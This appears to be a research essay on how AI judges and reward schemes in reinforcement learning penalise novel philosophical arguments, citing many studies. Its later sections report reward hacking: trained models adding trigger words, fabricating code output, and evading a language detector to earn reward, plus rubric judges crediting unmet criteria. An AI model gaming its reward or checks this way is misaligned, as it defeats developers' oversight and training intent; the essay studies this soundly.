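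For factual questions, a judge can sometimes fill gaps in an answer key by retrieving facts from other sources. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports on 26 answers that human annotators considered correct but that had been labeled wrong based on the references. Judges given only the references scored these answers between 0.29 and 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them between 0.65 and 0.78. Retrieval could help B in the same way, because a search might find the published experiments on how people understand Nozick's case, but it would help an unpublished argument much less.

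### Scoring against Wikipedia articles

Researchers who compare generated articles with Wikipedia often measure recall but not precision. In *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) present STORM, a system that researches a topic and writes an article about it. They scored its outlines by heading soft recall, which measures how well an outline covers the headings of the human-written article, allowing for different wording. GPT-4 scored 87.7% without research and 92.7% with STORM, so the structure of a Wikipedia article seems fairly predictable from its topic. Specific names in the headings were harder to predict, with recall of 34.8% without research and 45.9% with STORM.

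*Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (2025) prefers recall because no version of an article is definitive, so a generated article shouldn't lose points for including information that the human-written one lacks. *GEIS* (2026) similarly uses 20 of Wikipedia's Featured Articles as examples of high quality "rather than authoritative answers".

Scoring by recall would stop penalising B for its three original claims. But B would still score 0.33, against 1 for both A and C, because it omits two of the premises in the key. As with the keyword reward, B could recover those points by summarising the standard argument first. But a policy trained on recall alone would also learn to include every familiar point, relevant or not.

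*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven research agents, which are AI systems that search the web and write reports. The agents wrote on the topics of 100 recent Wikipedia Good Articles, which have passed a quality review. One test measured how many of the facts in the Wikipedia article also appeared in the agent's. The best agent covered 30.8%. In the other test, a judge compared the two articles on 39 criteria from Wikipedia's guidelines and picked a winner on each. Its choices agreed with human ones in 83.6% of 390 comparisons.

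This second part scores articles directly by Wikipedia's editorial rules. Under one criterion, an article should give each aspect of its subject "a weight proportional to its treatment" in reliable published material. An article on the experience machine that devoted half its length to B's argument could lose on this criterion even if the argument were the best available. This criterion is fair for encyclopedia articles, but a developer who used it to reward philosophical essays would discourage original work.

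The agents did best in philosophy and religion, where they won 56.2% of comparisons on average, compared with 16.6% in history. With 100 articles spread over 15 categories, the philosophy result may depend on only a few articles. Wang and colleagues also found agents tended to do better on topics with more page views, probably because there is more about them online. These results suggest agents can summarise popular topics in philosophy and religion well by Wikipedia's standards, which is a different skill from finding new arguments.

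Wang and colleagues also counted statements that contradicted the Wikipedia article, and they interpret a high rate as a sign of fabricated or unreliable information. This is reasonable for dates and quantities. But a philosophy essay may contradict a reference because its author has found a mistake in the standard view.

### The missing experiment in philosophy

The closest study in subject matter is *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026). It re-examines MoReBench, a benchmark that scores models' reasoning about moral dilemmas with a separate rubric for each scenario. The earlier results seemed to show that models reason poorly about ethics. The reanalysis attributes part of this finding to the wording and coverage of the rubrics, and recommends that future benchmarks "allow for more than one reasonable path through a case".

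This is evidence that scores for moral reasoning can depend on what the rubric's writers happened to include. It doesn't show how many points a sound argument loses when it isn't in the rubric, because the study didn't compare equally good arguments that differed only in whether the rubric covered them.

No published experiment appears to have made that comparison for philosophical arguments, with a rubric, an encyclopedia entry or any other reference. The same judge would need to score both arguments in each matched pair, with and without the reference. Experimenters could start from the expert-rated critiques collected by Cooper and colleagues, but they would still have to find or write suitable references and check which arguments those references contain.

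## Whether the penalty disappears when the reference is removed

Removing the reference answer might not remove the penalty. Response B in the experience-machine example could no longer lose points for differing from the paragraph on Nozick, but the judge would still apply its own standard for a good argument, and that standard might favour the same arguments a reference would have contained.

A developer could check this by having the judge score the same responses with and without the reference, and calculating the novelty penalty each time. The responses would still be sorted by whether the reference contains their argument, even when the judge can't see it. The reference's own contribution is then

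$$\text{effect of the reference} = P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}$$

where P is the penalty in each condition. In the invented figures, A beat B by 0.4 with the reference. If A still beat B by 0.15 without it, the reference would be responsible for 0.25 and removing it would leave 0.15. P_without could also be negative, which would mean the judge overrates unfamiliar arguments.

The penalty may persist without the reference, because language models learn from existing writing and may favor arguments that resemble it. But it may disappear if judges score anything that looks new too highly.

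### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report evidence of the first tendency in *Verbalized Sampling*. They model a rater's score for a response y to a prompt x as

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

where r_true is the response's actual quality and π_base is the probability that a base model, one trained only to predict text, would write that response. If α is positive, raters favour predictable text beyond what its quality deserves. The researchers call this typicality bias. They compared responses that raters had marked as equally correct and found that the more predictable ones tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness. Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, using two different base models.

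These estimates measure the bias in human raters, not in AI judges. Judges may well have inherited it, because developers use human ratings to train reward models and chat models. The estimates also concern wording as much as ideas, and B's argument could be written in such ordinary prose that a base model would give it almost the same probability as A's.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) looks at judges more directly. It found that different language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, most produced some version of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". The researchers also had 25 people rate each response in a set. Judges and reward models matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed about which response was better, even though the responses had similar overall quality.

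People often disagree in this way about philosophy, so a judge's scores may be least reliable there. This result suggests that replacing one judge with a panel of different models might not add much variety of opinion, but it doesn't show that the judges preferred the more familiar response.

### Questions that only look novel

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) present evidence of the opposite tendency. They used language models to identify the research questions behind 746 well-cited computer science papers. Six models then read the earlier work that a paper built on and proposed five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and whether it addressed a gap in the literature.

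When the judges saw one question at a time, GPT-5.5's best question averaged 2.79 for originality, compared with 2.03 for the published one. Two experts who didn't know which questions came from a model then compared questions for non-obviousness in 50 cases. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred each source when the questions were side by side.

| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question | Published question | Tie |
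|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The judges' figures look worse than they are, because GPT-5.5 had five attempts and only its best one counted. If a judge scored those five questions and the published one at random, without ties, one of GPT-5.5's would come first 83% of the time. The experts' verdicts are harder to dismiss, because GPT-5.5 usually lost to the published question despite its five attempts. But the two experts agreed with each other in only 60% of cases, and the published questions came from successful papers.

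The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to one background paper. When Sinhahajari and colleagues told the judges to score this specifically, the judges rated the published question as less tied to its sources in 82% to 90% of the 50 cases. So the judges could detect the problem but didn't take it into account when scoring novelty.

When the researchers removed some constraints from the prompt for writing questions, Gemini's questions became broader. Their average score for staying too close to a source fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as for the published questions. But Gemini, acting as judge, also lowered its originality scores for them from 2.39 to 1.90, so it may even have rewarded questions for staying close to a source. Both experts still preferred the published questions most of the time.

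A philosophy judge with this weakness might be impressed by an essay that claims to fill an overlooked gap in the literature on Nozick by asking what would happen if the experience machine had to be recharged every night. The question may well be new, but it is a small variation on Nozick's case, and B's doubt about what the refusals show matters much more.

### Scores that crowd into the middle

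Other studies have tested how well judges rate the novelty of ideas on a scale. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) draws on 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Peer reviewers had already scored the papers' novelty, and the researchers kept only papers whose reviewers largely agreed. They converted the scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven models then judged 277 of the ideas using summaries of related work but no reference answers.

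The models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4. None identified any of the 15 ideas that the reviewers had scored 1, and five of the seven didn't identify any of the 34 scored 5. On average, the best models' scores were 0.93 points away from the reviewers'. A judge that always answered 3 would have been off by only 0.86.

Yet the models' written explanations covered most of the reviewers' points. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and suggest that models form a better judgment than they express. To test this, they had a model reason about an idea without scoring it, then trained a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' score from the model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning.

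This improved on the best competing method by an average of 22.3% and produced more scores at the extremes. Performance was still poor, at 20 to 25 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The classifier had also learned from about 1,100 ideas with reviewers' scores. But fine-tuning whole models on such data worked less well, so the extra data probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

A narrow range of scores alone won't necessarily harm training, because GRPO usually divides by the spread within each group. But if a judge gives nearly every essay a 3 or a 4, it can't distinguish an important new argument from a minor one, and small differences in wording may decide which essay gets the 4.

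These experiments measure whether judges can recognise novelty. The novelty penalty concerns the quality score a novel argument receives, and a judge could be bad at recognising novelty but still score soundness fairly. The results matter more directly to a developer who adds points for originality to try to offset the penalty.

### Verdicts that depend on the prompt

Such a developer would also have to choose a prompt, and the choice can matter a lot. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of research ideas and asked which was more novel. The more novel idea in each pair came from an accepted ICLR paper whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The other either came from a rejected paper whose originality reviewers had disputed or was written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a single attempt.

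One prompt stated that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not. Another left this out and asked only which idea was novel. Omitting the statement lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points on pairs that included a generated idea and altered 55.8% of its verdicts. On pairs of human ideas, the difference was about 7 points for GPT-5.4 but 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt that works well with one judge, or on one kind of text, may therefore fail with another.

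Despite this instability, any bias that the prompt introduces is systematic within a training run, because a developer usually picks one prompt and keeps it for thousands of updates. The bias therefore does not average out, and the developer may not know its direction.

Some results suggest that judges give too much credit for superficial novelty. When the standard prompt's warning against trivial or incremental contributions was removed, every judge did worse on pairs that included a generated idea, while accuracy on pairs of human ideas mostly changed little. Sternlicht and colleagues also had a computer science professor examine 30 pairs, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong. The professor preferred the human idea every time.

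Searching the literature helped only some judges establish what is new, and it sometimes made judges worse. The researchers read ten cases in which search results had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge, like the reviewers, had considered a combination of two concepts novel. After reading separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". A judge could dismiss B's argument in the same way, because it combines Nozick's inference with a survey of how people understood his case. The search results would show that both already exist, but that doesn't establish whether anyone had combined them or whether the conclusion follows.

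### Judging research proposals without an answer key

Judges in the experiments on novelty assess only one quality, whereas *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested overall judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for research on AI safety, and ten experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that the same researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores.

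Each judge saw the scoring guidelines but no model answer, and had to predict which of two proposals the researcher had scored higher. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and the other 18 models were within the range expected from guessing. Human experts would get an estimated 77%, based on scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the first researcher's discussion. A more common measure, which compares only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

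Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's result was uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing each batch of 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. The objection is reasonable if their labels are treated as the truth about which research is best, but other researchers working under the same limits agreed with the labels much more often than the models did.

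Part of the models' difficulty came from the question each proposal was meant to answer. When both proposals addressed the same question, Fable 5 was right 31% of the time when shown the question and 47% when not. The guidelines told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but many of the models' explanations did. These figures are rough because there were only 18 such pairs, but they suggest that a judge without a reference answer can still look for conformity to something else in the prompt. An essay arguing that "Does Nozick's experience machine refute hedonism?" is a badly framed question might lose points for this reason.

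Models can do well at research when experiments supply the feedback. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power the best human expert used to reach the same result. That task rewards learning from experimental results, but a judge of proposals or philosophical essays has no such results to learn from.

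### Agreement does not show which way a judge errs

An overall rate such as 60% can't reveal whether a judge undervalues or overvalues novel work. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains one novel and one standard argument, and experts prefer the novel one in half of them. Three very different judges could then have the same accuracy:

| Judge | Correct when experts prefer the novel argument | Correct when experts prefer the standard one | Accuracy |
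|---|---|---|---|
| Favours standard arguments | 10 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 60% |
| Favours novel arguments | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 60% |
| Favours neither | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% |

Baig and colleagues had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more novel, then compared these ratings with the experts' preferences and the models' own predictions. The experts tended to prefer the proposals that the models considered more novel (correlations from 0.36 to 0.51), but the models' predictions were nearly unrelated to their own novelty ratings (−0.22 to 0.12). The predictions depended much more on which proposal the models considered more important, which was only weakly related to the experts' preferences.

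The models therefore seem to have detected novelty without predicting that it would matter to the researchers. Ignoring novelty can penalize novel proposals even if a judge is not biased against new ideas. If experts count novelty as part of quality, a standard proposal with the same expert score as a novel one will usually be stronger in some other way, so a judge that ignores novelty will prefer it. The effect should be smaller if experts rate only whether an argument is sound.

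This is a correlation in 92 pairs, many of which share proposals, and one model wrote all the proposals. It is compatible with the results on research questions, because a judge could overrate a text's novelty when asked about novelty and still give novelty too little weight when asked about overall quality. In that case, rewarding novelty separately would correct the low weight but would rely on the judge's poor assessment of novelty.

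### Training for plausibility

There is also a general argument that a judge without a reference will favour established views. When no proof or experiment can settle a question, the judge has to go by how plausible an argument seems, and what seems plausible to a language model depends on the writing it learned from. A judge trained only on ancient Greek texts, for instance, might find Aristotle's defence of slavery more plausible than the case against it. Removing a reference that summarises the established views would then leave the judge relying on the writing that contains them. Training a model with that judge's scores would favour arguments that fit this writing, whether or not they are true.

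The best reply is that plausible steps can lead to a conclusion that the tradition finds implausible. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued against the view that knowledge is justified true belief by describing cases in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Most philosophers agreed that these weren't cases of knowledge and gave up the definition. The intuitions they already had were enough to overturn their theory. B's argument works in a similar way. Someone who accepts Nozick's conclusion can still agree that many people were answering about a different case, and that their answers are weak evidence about Nozick's.

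This reply seems right about arguments like B's, provided the judge scores the steps and doesn't mark the argument down for its conclusion. It helps less if a good argument starts from a premise that the tradition rejects. Human philosophers have the same difficulty, but they disagree with one another and some defend unpopular premises for decades, whereas a single judge with a fixed prompt applies one set of intuitions to every response.

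### What remains without a reference

Suppose the judge scores the three responses on the experience machine without the Nozick paragraph and gives A 0.85, B 0.70 and C 0.70, which are also invented scores. B gains 0.2 because it no longer has to match the paragraph. C's score is unchanged because it loses the credit for matching but the judge misses its invalid inference. The average is 0.75, so training would make A more likely and reduce the likelihood of B and C equally. B no longer scores below C, a flawed restatement of the standard argument, but the policy still learns to prefer A and gets no signal that B reasons better than C.

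How realistic this is depends on the judge. A judge that could have answered the question well might catch C's mistake, and one that overrates novelty might score B above A. The available evidence doesn't settle whether the remaining effect on novel philosophical arguments is a penalty or a bonus, let alone how large it is.

Removing the reference also makes omissions harder to find. A philosopher can read the Nozick paragraph, see that it leaves out the doubts about the survey responses, and add them. The judge's own preferences aren't written down, so a developer could discover them only by having the judge score many arguments that experts had already rated.

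## What reinforcement learning does with a consistent penalty

The harm a novelty penalty does depends on how the algorithm turns scores into updates and on whether the judge penalises the same kind of argument every time. This holds whether the penalty comes from the reference or from the judge's own preferences.

### From scores to advantages

GRPO favours responses that score above their group's average. To calculate the group-relative advantage, it usually divides each response's distance from that average by the spread of the rewards:

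$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{SD}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread equal to the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose the policy writes eight essays on the experience machine. Four give the standard argument soundly, two give sound novel arguments like response B's, and two are unsound. A perfect judge would give 1 to the six sound essays and 0 to the others. The mean would be 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each sound essay would have an advantage of +0.58 and each unsound essay an advantage of −1.73.

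If the judge also rejects the two novel essays, the mean and the SD are both 0.5, so the standard essays get +1 and the other four get −1. Training then pushes the sound novel essays down as hard as the unsound essays, and it pushes the standard essays up harder than it would with a perfect judge.

### Small penalties can have large effects

A judge that gives partial scores can be almost as harmful. Suppose six standard essays score 0.80 and two equally good novel ones score 0.60. The mean is 0.75 and the SD is 0.087, so each novel essay gets an advantage of −1.73, as the unsound essays did under the perfect judge. If the novel essays score 0.78 instead, the gap shrinks to 0.02, but the SD shrinks in proportion, so they still get −1.73. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training recommender systems, proves that multiplying every gap in a group by the same positive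 number leaves the advantages unchanged.

This extreme case assumes the scores have no noise. If the judge's scores also varied at random with an SD of 0.1, the formula in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) implies that a novel essay would fall below the group average about 95% of the time with the larger gap, but only about 56% of the time with the smaller one. The noise also increases the spread of scores, so a novel essay's average advantage with the smaller gap would be only about −0.15.

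One very bad essay has a similar effect. If five standard essays score 0.80, two novel ones 0.78 and one essay 0, the standard essays get +0.40 and the novel ones +0.32. A small penalty therefore matters most when the essays would otherwise score nearly the same. This probably happens more often as the policy improves and stops writing very bad essays.

Developers can avoid some of this by leaving out the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced a variant called Dr. GRPO, whose advantage is just the reward minus the group mean. The novel essays would then get −0.15 with the larger gap and −0.015 with the smaller one. Dividing by the SD of a whole batch of prompts instead also makes the size of the gap matter again. There are other reasons to avoid dividing by the group's SD. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that this makes updates noisiest on prompts where the rewards barely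 differ, and *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that training was more stable without it when rewards were tightly bunched.

A small penalty can still add up over many updates. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised update that multiplies each response's probability by e^(βR), where R is the response's reward and β sets the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a quarter of the policy's essays are novel and β is 0.1. If novel essays score 0.2 lower than standard ones, their share falls to about 4% after 100 updates. If they score 0.02 lower, their share is still 21% after 100 updates but falls to about 4% after 1,000. Real training is less regular, but leaving out the division would probably only slow the decline in novel essays.

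Leaving out the division by the SD also doesn't help when the reward depends only on rank. In the method Motwani and colleagues propose, a judge compares responses in pairs, and each response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Suppose the judge always prefers a standard essay to a novel one, however slightly, and otherwise chooses at random. With six standard essays and two novel ones, a standard essay wins 64% of its comparisons on average and a novel one 7%. The novel essays' average reward is then 0.43 below the group mean, even before any division.

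### Random and systematic errors

Judges make many mistakes that do much less harm than this. Suppose a judge's errors depend only on whether a response is sound and are otherwise random. If it accepts 10% of unsound responses and rejects 20% of sound ones, sound responses earn 0.8 on average and unsound ones 0.1. The difference is 0.7. In general, the difference is

$$J = 1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate}$$

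Gupta and Joshi explain that subtracting the group mean leaves an average training signal equal to the correct one multiplied by J. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. The policy should learn more slowly if J is positive, learn nothing if it is zero, and get worse if it is negative.

The judge that rejects both novel essays has a false rejection rate of one in three, no false acceptances, and a J of 0.67. A judge that rejected a third of the sound essays at random would have the same rates. The table compares the average advantages under the two judges, without dividing by the standard deviation.

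| Essays | Perfect judge | Rejects a third of sound essays at random | Rejects only novel essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and sound (4) | +0.25 | +0.17 | +0.50 |
| Novel and sound (2) | +0.25 | +0.17 | −0.50 |
| Unsound (2) | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the judge's errors are random, training still favours sound essays, whether their arguments are standard or novel, but if the judge consistently penalises novel arguments, training favours only the standard ones. A developer can't tell which kind of judge they have from its overall error rate.

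Experiments confirm that policies can often tolerate random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every result for all the responses to a prompt. When they did this 20% of the time, the average score stayed within one point of the 89.0% reached without errors, although the margin of error included a loss of almost three points.

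Reversing the rewards for a whole group of responses reverses all its advantages. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one. When p is 20%, the average advantage keeps the correct sign and 60% of its size. Errors in individual responses' rewards seemed to do more harm. Tolerance for errors also varies between models. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, against 75.9% without errors, while a Llama model's performance collapsed when 30% were reversed.

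Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, and they note that this doesn't model a checker with persistent blind spots. A judge that never credits a certain argument has such a blind spot, so we can infer little about the novelty penalty from these results.

A systematic error can also disappear from the statistics without anyone correcting it. If the policy stops writing novel essays, the judge in the table will no longer reject any sound essays. Its false rejection rate will fall from 33% to zero, although it would still reject a novel essay if given one.

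### When a checker always rejects one kind of correct answer

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of systematic reward errors directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can check these sums exactly, they could add known errors to the rewards and still measure how often the models were right. With a correct checker, both models improved from about 20% of answers correct to about 90%.

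| Error added to the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejected correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejected correct answers written in English | A longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepted answers that were only close | Improvement stopped early |
| Accepted any response containing a certain word | Improvement stopped early or accuracy collapsed, depending on the word |

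The English test was the most extreme case of false rejection. At first, the checker rejected nearly every correct answer. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy began to rise. OLMo learned to write in a way that the language-detection program misclassified. Both models could avoid the false rejections and still solve the problem.

False acceptances did more damage. With one word as the trigger, the models mostly kept calculating correctly and just added the word. But when the trigger was a word associated with programming, OLMo began to write code and make up the code's output. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy was 0.6% with this error and 85.6% without it. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by whether responses containing the trigger were better or worse than average before training, since rewarding a habit that goes with poor answers teaches the model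 to give poor answers.

False rejections mostly cause delay, but they would probably do more lasting harm when they penalize novel arguments. This is an inference, because nobody appears to have run the experiment with philosophical essays. In arithmetic, a policy can avoid a format or a language and still give correct answers, since a sum is just as correct in Chinese as in English. In philosophy, the policy would learn to avoid the new argument itself. It could recover all its lost reward by giving the standard argument, and a graph of its scores would show a delay followed by a full recovery, but its essays would no longer contain the new arguments a researcher was looking for.

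The loss might be smaller if the judge objects only to what an essay leaves out. The policy could then learn to give the standard argument first and B's afterwards, much as Qwen kept its arithmetic and changed its language. This wouldn't work if the judge objects to B's conclusion. Even if it did work, the reward wouldn't favour keeping B's argument, because an essay with only the standard argument would score at least as well.

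Egashira and colleagues also note an exception to their result. If a checker rejects every answer in some domain, the model gets no useful signal there, and training can at best leave its performance in that domain flat. Something similar could happen with a philosophical question on which the standard arguments all fail. A judge that accepted only standard arguments would reject every sound essay, so the model would have no sound way to earn the reward. The TinyV results showed that naturally occurring false rejections can do lasting harm even in mathematics.

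Two remedies from this research would be hard to apply to philosophy. Egashira and colleagues found that using the correct checker at every tenth step largely repaired the damage in the cases where improvement had stopped early. In philosophy, expert ratings would have to replace the correct checker. Experts would give equally good standard and novel essays the same score, so those updates would favour neither kind, but the judge would still favour the standard essays in all the others.

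Gupta and Joshi describe the other remedy, which sends about 10% of rejected answers to a second model, uses the results to estimate the false rejection rate, and adjusts the updates to compensate. When false rejections depended on the answer's format, this raised a policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. For philosophical essays, the second model would have to identify sound arguments that the judge had wrongly rejected, and it might well share the judge's preferences.

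### When weak essays also pass

A rubric judge may accept essays that cover the expected points badly. If the judge in the example rejects the two novel essays but accepts the two unsound ones, the standard and unsound essays get +0.58 and the novel ones get −1.73. J is then 1 − 1 − 0.33 = −0.33. If training removed the novel essays and kept the other two kinds in the same proportion, the share of sound essays would fall from 75% to 67%.

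*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how false acceptances change during training. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving in the way the developer intended. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models, which were not used in training, checked the results. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the last check and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

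| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

So under the weak judge, the policy hadn't met most of the criteria that it newly appeared to satisfy late in training. Both judges wrongly gave credit for points that a response had made only in part, had never stated, or had addressed only in general terms. On a philosophy rubric, a judge like this might credit response C with explaining why the refusals count against hedonism just because C discusses the subject.

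A stronger judge didn't fully solve the problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, panel models using the rubric preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.10 for relevance.

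Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are part of the cause. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of some content or feature, and only 8.6% to correctness or avoiding faults. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the judges without a rubric may have their own biases.

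### A bonus only for accepted answers

Some researchers add a bonus for responses that differ from the usual ones. Most of this work is meant to keep training from making a policy's responses too alike, a problem that can occur even with a perfect checker.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a version of OLMo3-7B on logic puzzles and tested it on difficult mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model better at carrying through a line of reasoning but less likely to try alternatives. It proposed tentative ideas about 70% less often than before and backtracked about 80% less often.

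The researchers then added a bonus for unusual solutions, which they paid only if the solution was correct:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R + 0.1 \, z \; \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$$

Here **1**[correct] is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for any other. z measures how unlikely the response's wording was according to a frozen copy of the original model, compared with the other correct solutions to the same puzzle, and is limited to between −2 and 2. The researchers calculated it from only the 100 least likely tokens in each response, because most tokens in a long solution are predictable.

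With the bonus, the model solved 36% of the hardest mathematics problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 29% without it. Its success rate on a single attempt barely changed (3.2% with the bonus, 2.8% without). The bonus therefore seems to have preserved a wider range of approaches, although the researchers tested only one base model.

The method suits puzzles because the program accepts every correct solution, however the model reached it. The judge in the example doesn't do this. It rejected both novel essays, so **1**[correct] is 0 for them and they get no bonus. The bonus goes to whichever of the four standard essays have the most unusual wording. If the judge gives 1 to the standard essays and 0 to the rest, the bonus raises the novel essays' advantage only from −1 to −0.99.

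A bonus like this can help when the judge lowers an argument's score without rejecting it. In the earlier invented scores, A had 0.9, B 0.5 and C 0.7. Suppose the acceptance threshold is 0.4 and B's wording is unusual, while A's and C's are equally ordinary. With a weight of 0.1, B would rise to 0.64, just above C, which would fall to 0.63, and A would fall to 0.83. Raising the weight to about 0.19 would bring B level with A. But a developer couldn't choose the right weight without knowing the size of the penalty. And since z measures wording, a standard essay in unusual language could receive the same bonus.

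### A bonus for every unusual answer

Motwani and colleagues tried a bonus that doesn't depend on the judge's verdict. They were training Qwen3-4B to write short stories, and adapted a method from *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025). As a model processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers that represent the text internally. The researchers averaged and compressed these into one list h for each story, and calculated

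$$\text{bonus} = h^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} h$$

where Σ summarises the directions in which the group's lists point. The bonus is large when a story's list points in a direction that few of the others share. They standardised it within the group and added it to every story's reward with a weight of 0.1, whatever the judge thought of the story.

| Test | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
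| FictionBench, win rate against the original model | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Creative Writing v3, win rate against the original model | 69.3% | 48.9% |
| LechMazur writing score | 80.9 | 82.2 |

The Creative Writing win rate ranged from 51.4% to 72.1% when only the order in which training introduced the judging criteria changed, so the fall on that test may be partly chance. The fall on FictionBench is harder to attribute to chance, because the win rate there was at least 73.9% under every order tried.

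The researchers also added a "usefulness" bonus for stories that made the others in the group easier to predict. Together, the two bonuses gave 66.0% on FictionBench and 82.3 on LechMazur. For philosophical essays, the usefulness bonus might favour the standard argument, because an essay that makes it would help predict the many others that make it too.

An unconditional bonus could reward B even after the judge had rejected it, but it would also reward bad essays that are unusual. Suppose the judge gives 1 to standard essays and 0 to both B and an incoherent essay about the experience machine. The bonus would have to exceed 1 to lift B above the standard essays. If the incoherent essay is just as unusual, it would get the same bonus, so no choice of weight can favour B over it. Motwani and colleagues seem to have had a similar risk in mind, since they put originality last among their 13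 judging criteria so that the model wouldn't pursue novelty at the expense of coherence.

Dividing by the SD can also distort a bonus. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, a bonus for how much the responses differ from each other is the same for both, so it cancels out. In larger groups, dividing by the SD changed the balance of answers that training settled on, and the change didn't depend on group size in any simple way.

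### Rewards that allow for uncertainty

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise diversity bonuses on similar grounds. They show that multiplying the reward by a measure of diversity can make a varied policy with low rewards look better than a less varied one with higher rewards. Their alternative, ROSA, replaces the single reward with several possible ones, such as the scores of different judges. For each possible reward R, it counts only the best of n responses y₁ to y_n:

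$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, \dots, y_n}\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\max_i R(y_i)\right]$$

Suppose one judge accepts only the standard argument and another accepts only B's. The developer trusts the first judge more, and weights its verdict 0.8 and the second judge's 0.2. If the reward is the weighted average of the two verdicts, the best policy always gives the standard argument and gets a reward of 0.8. Under ROSA, a set of essays scores higher if each judge accepts at least one essay in it. The best policy then gives B's argument 20% of the time with n = 2 and about 45% of the time with n = 8.

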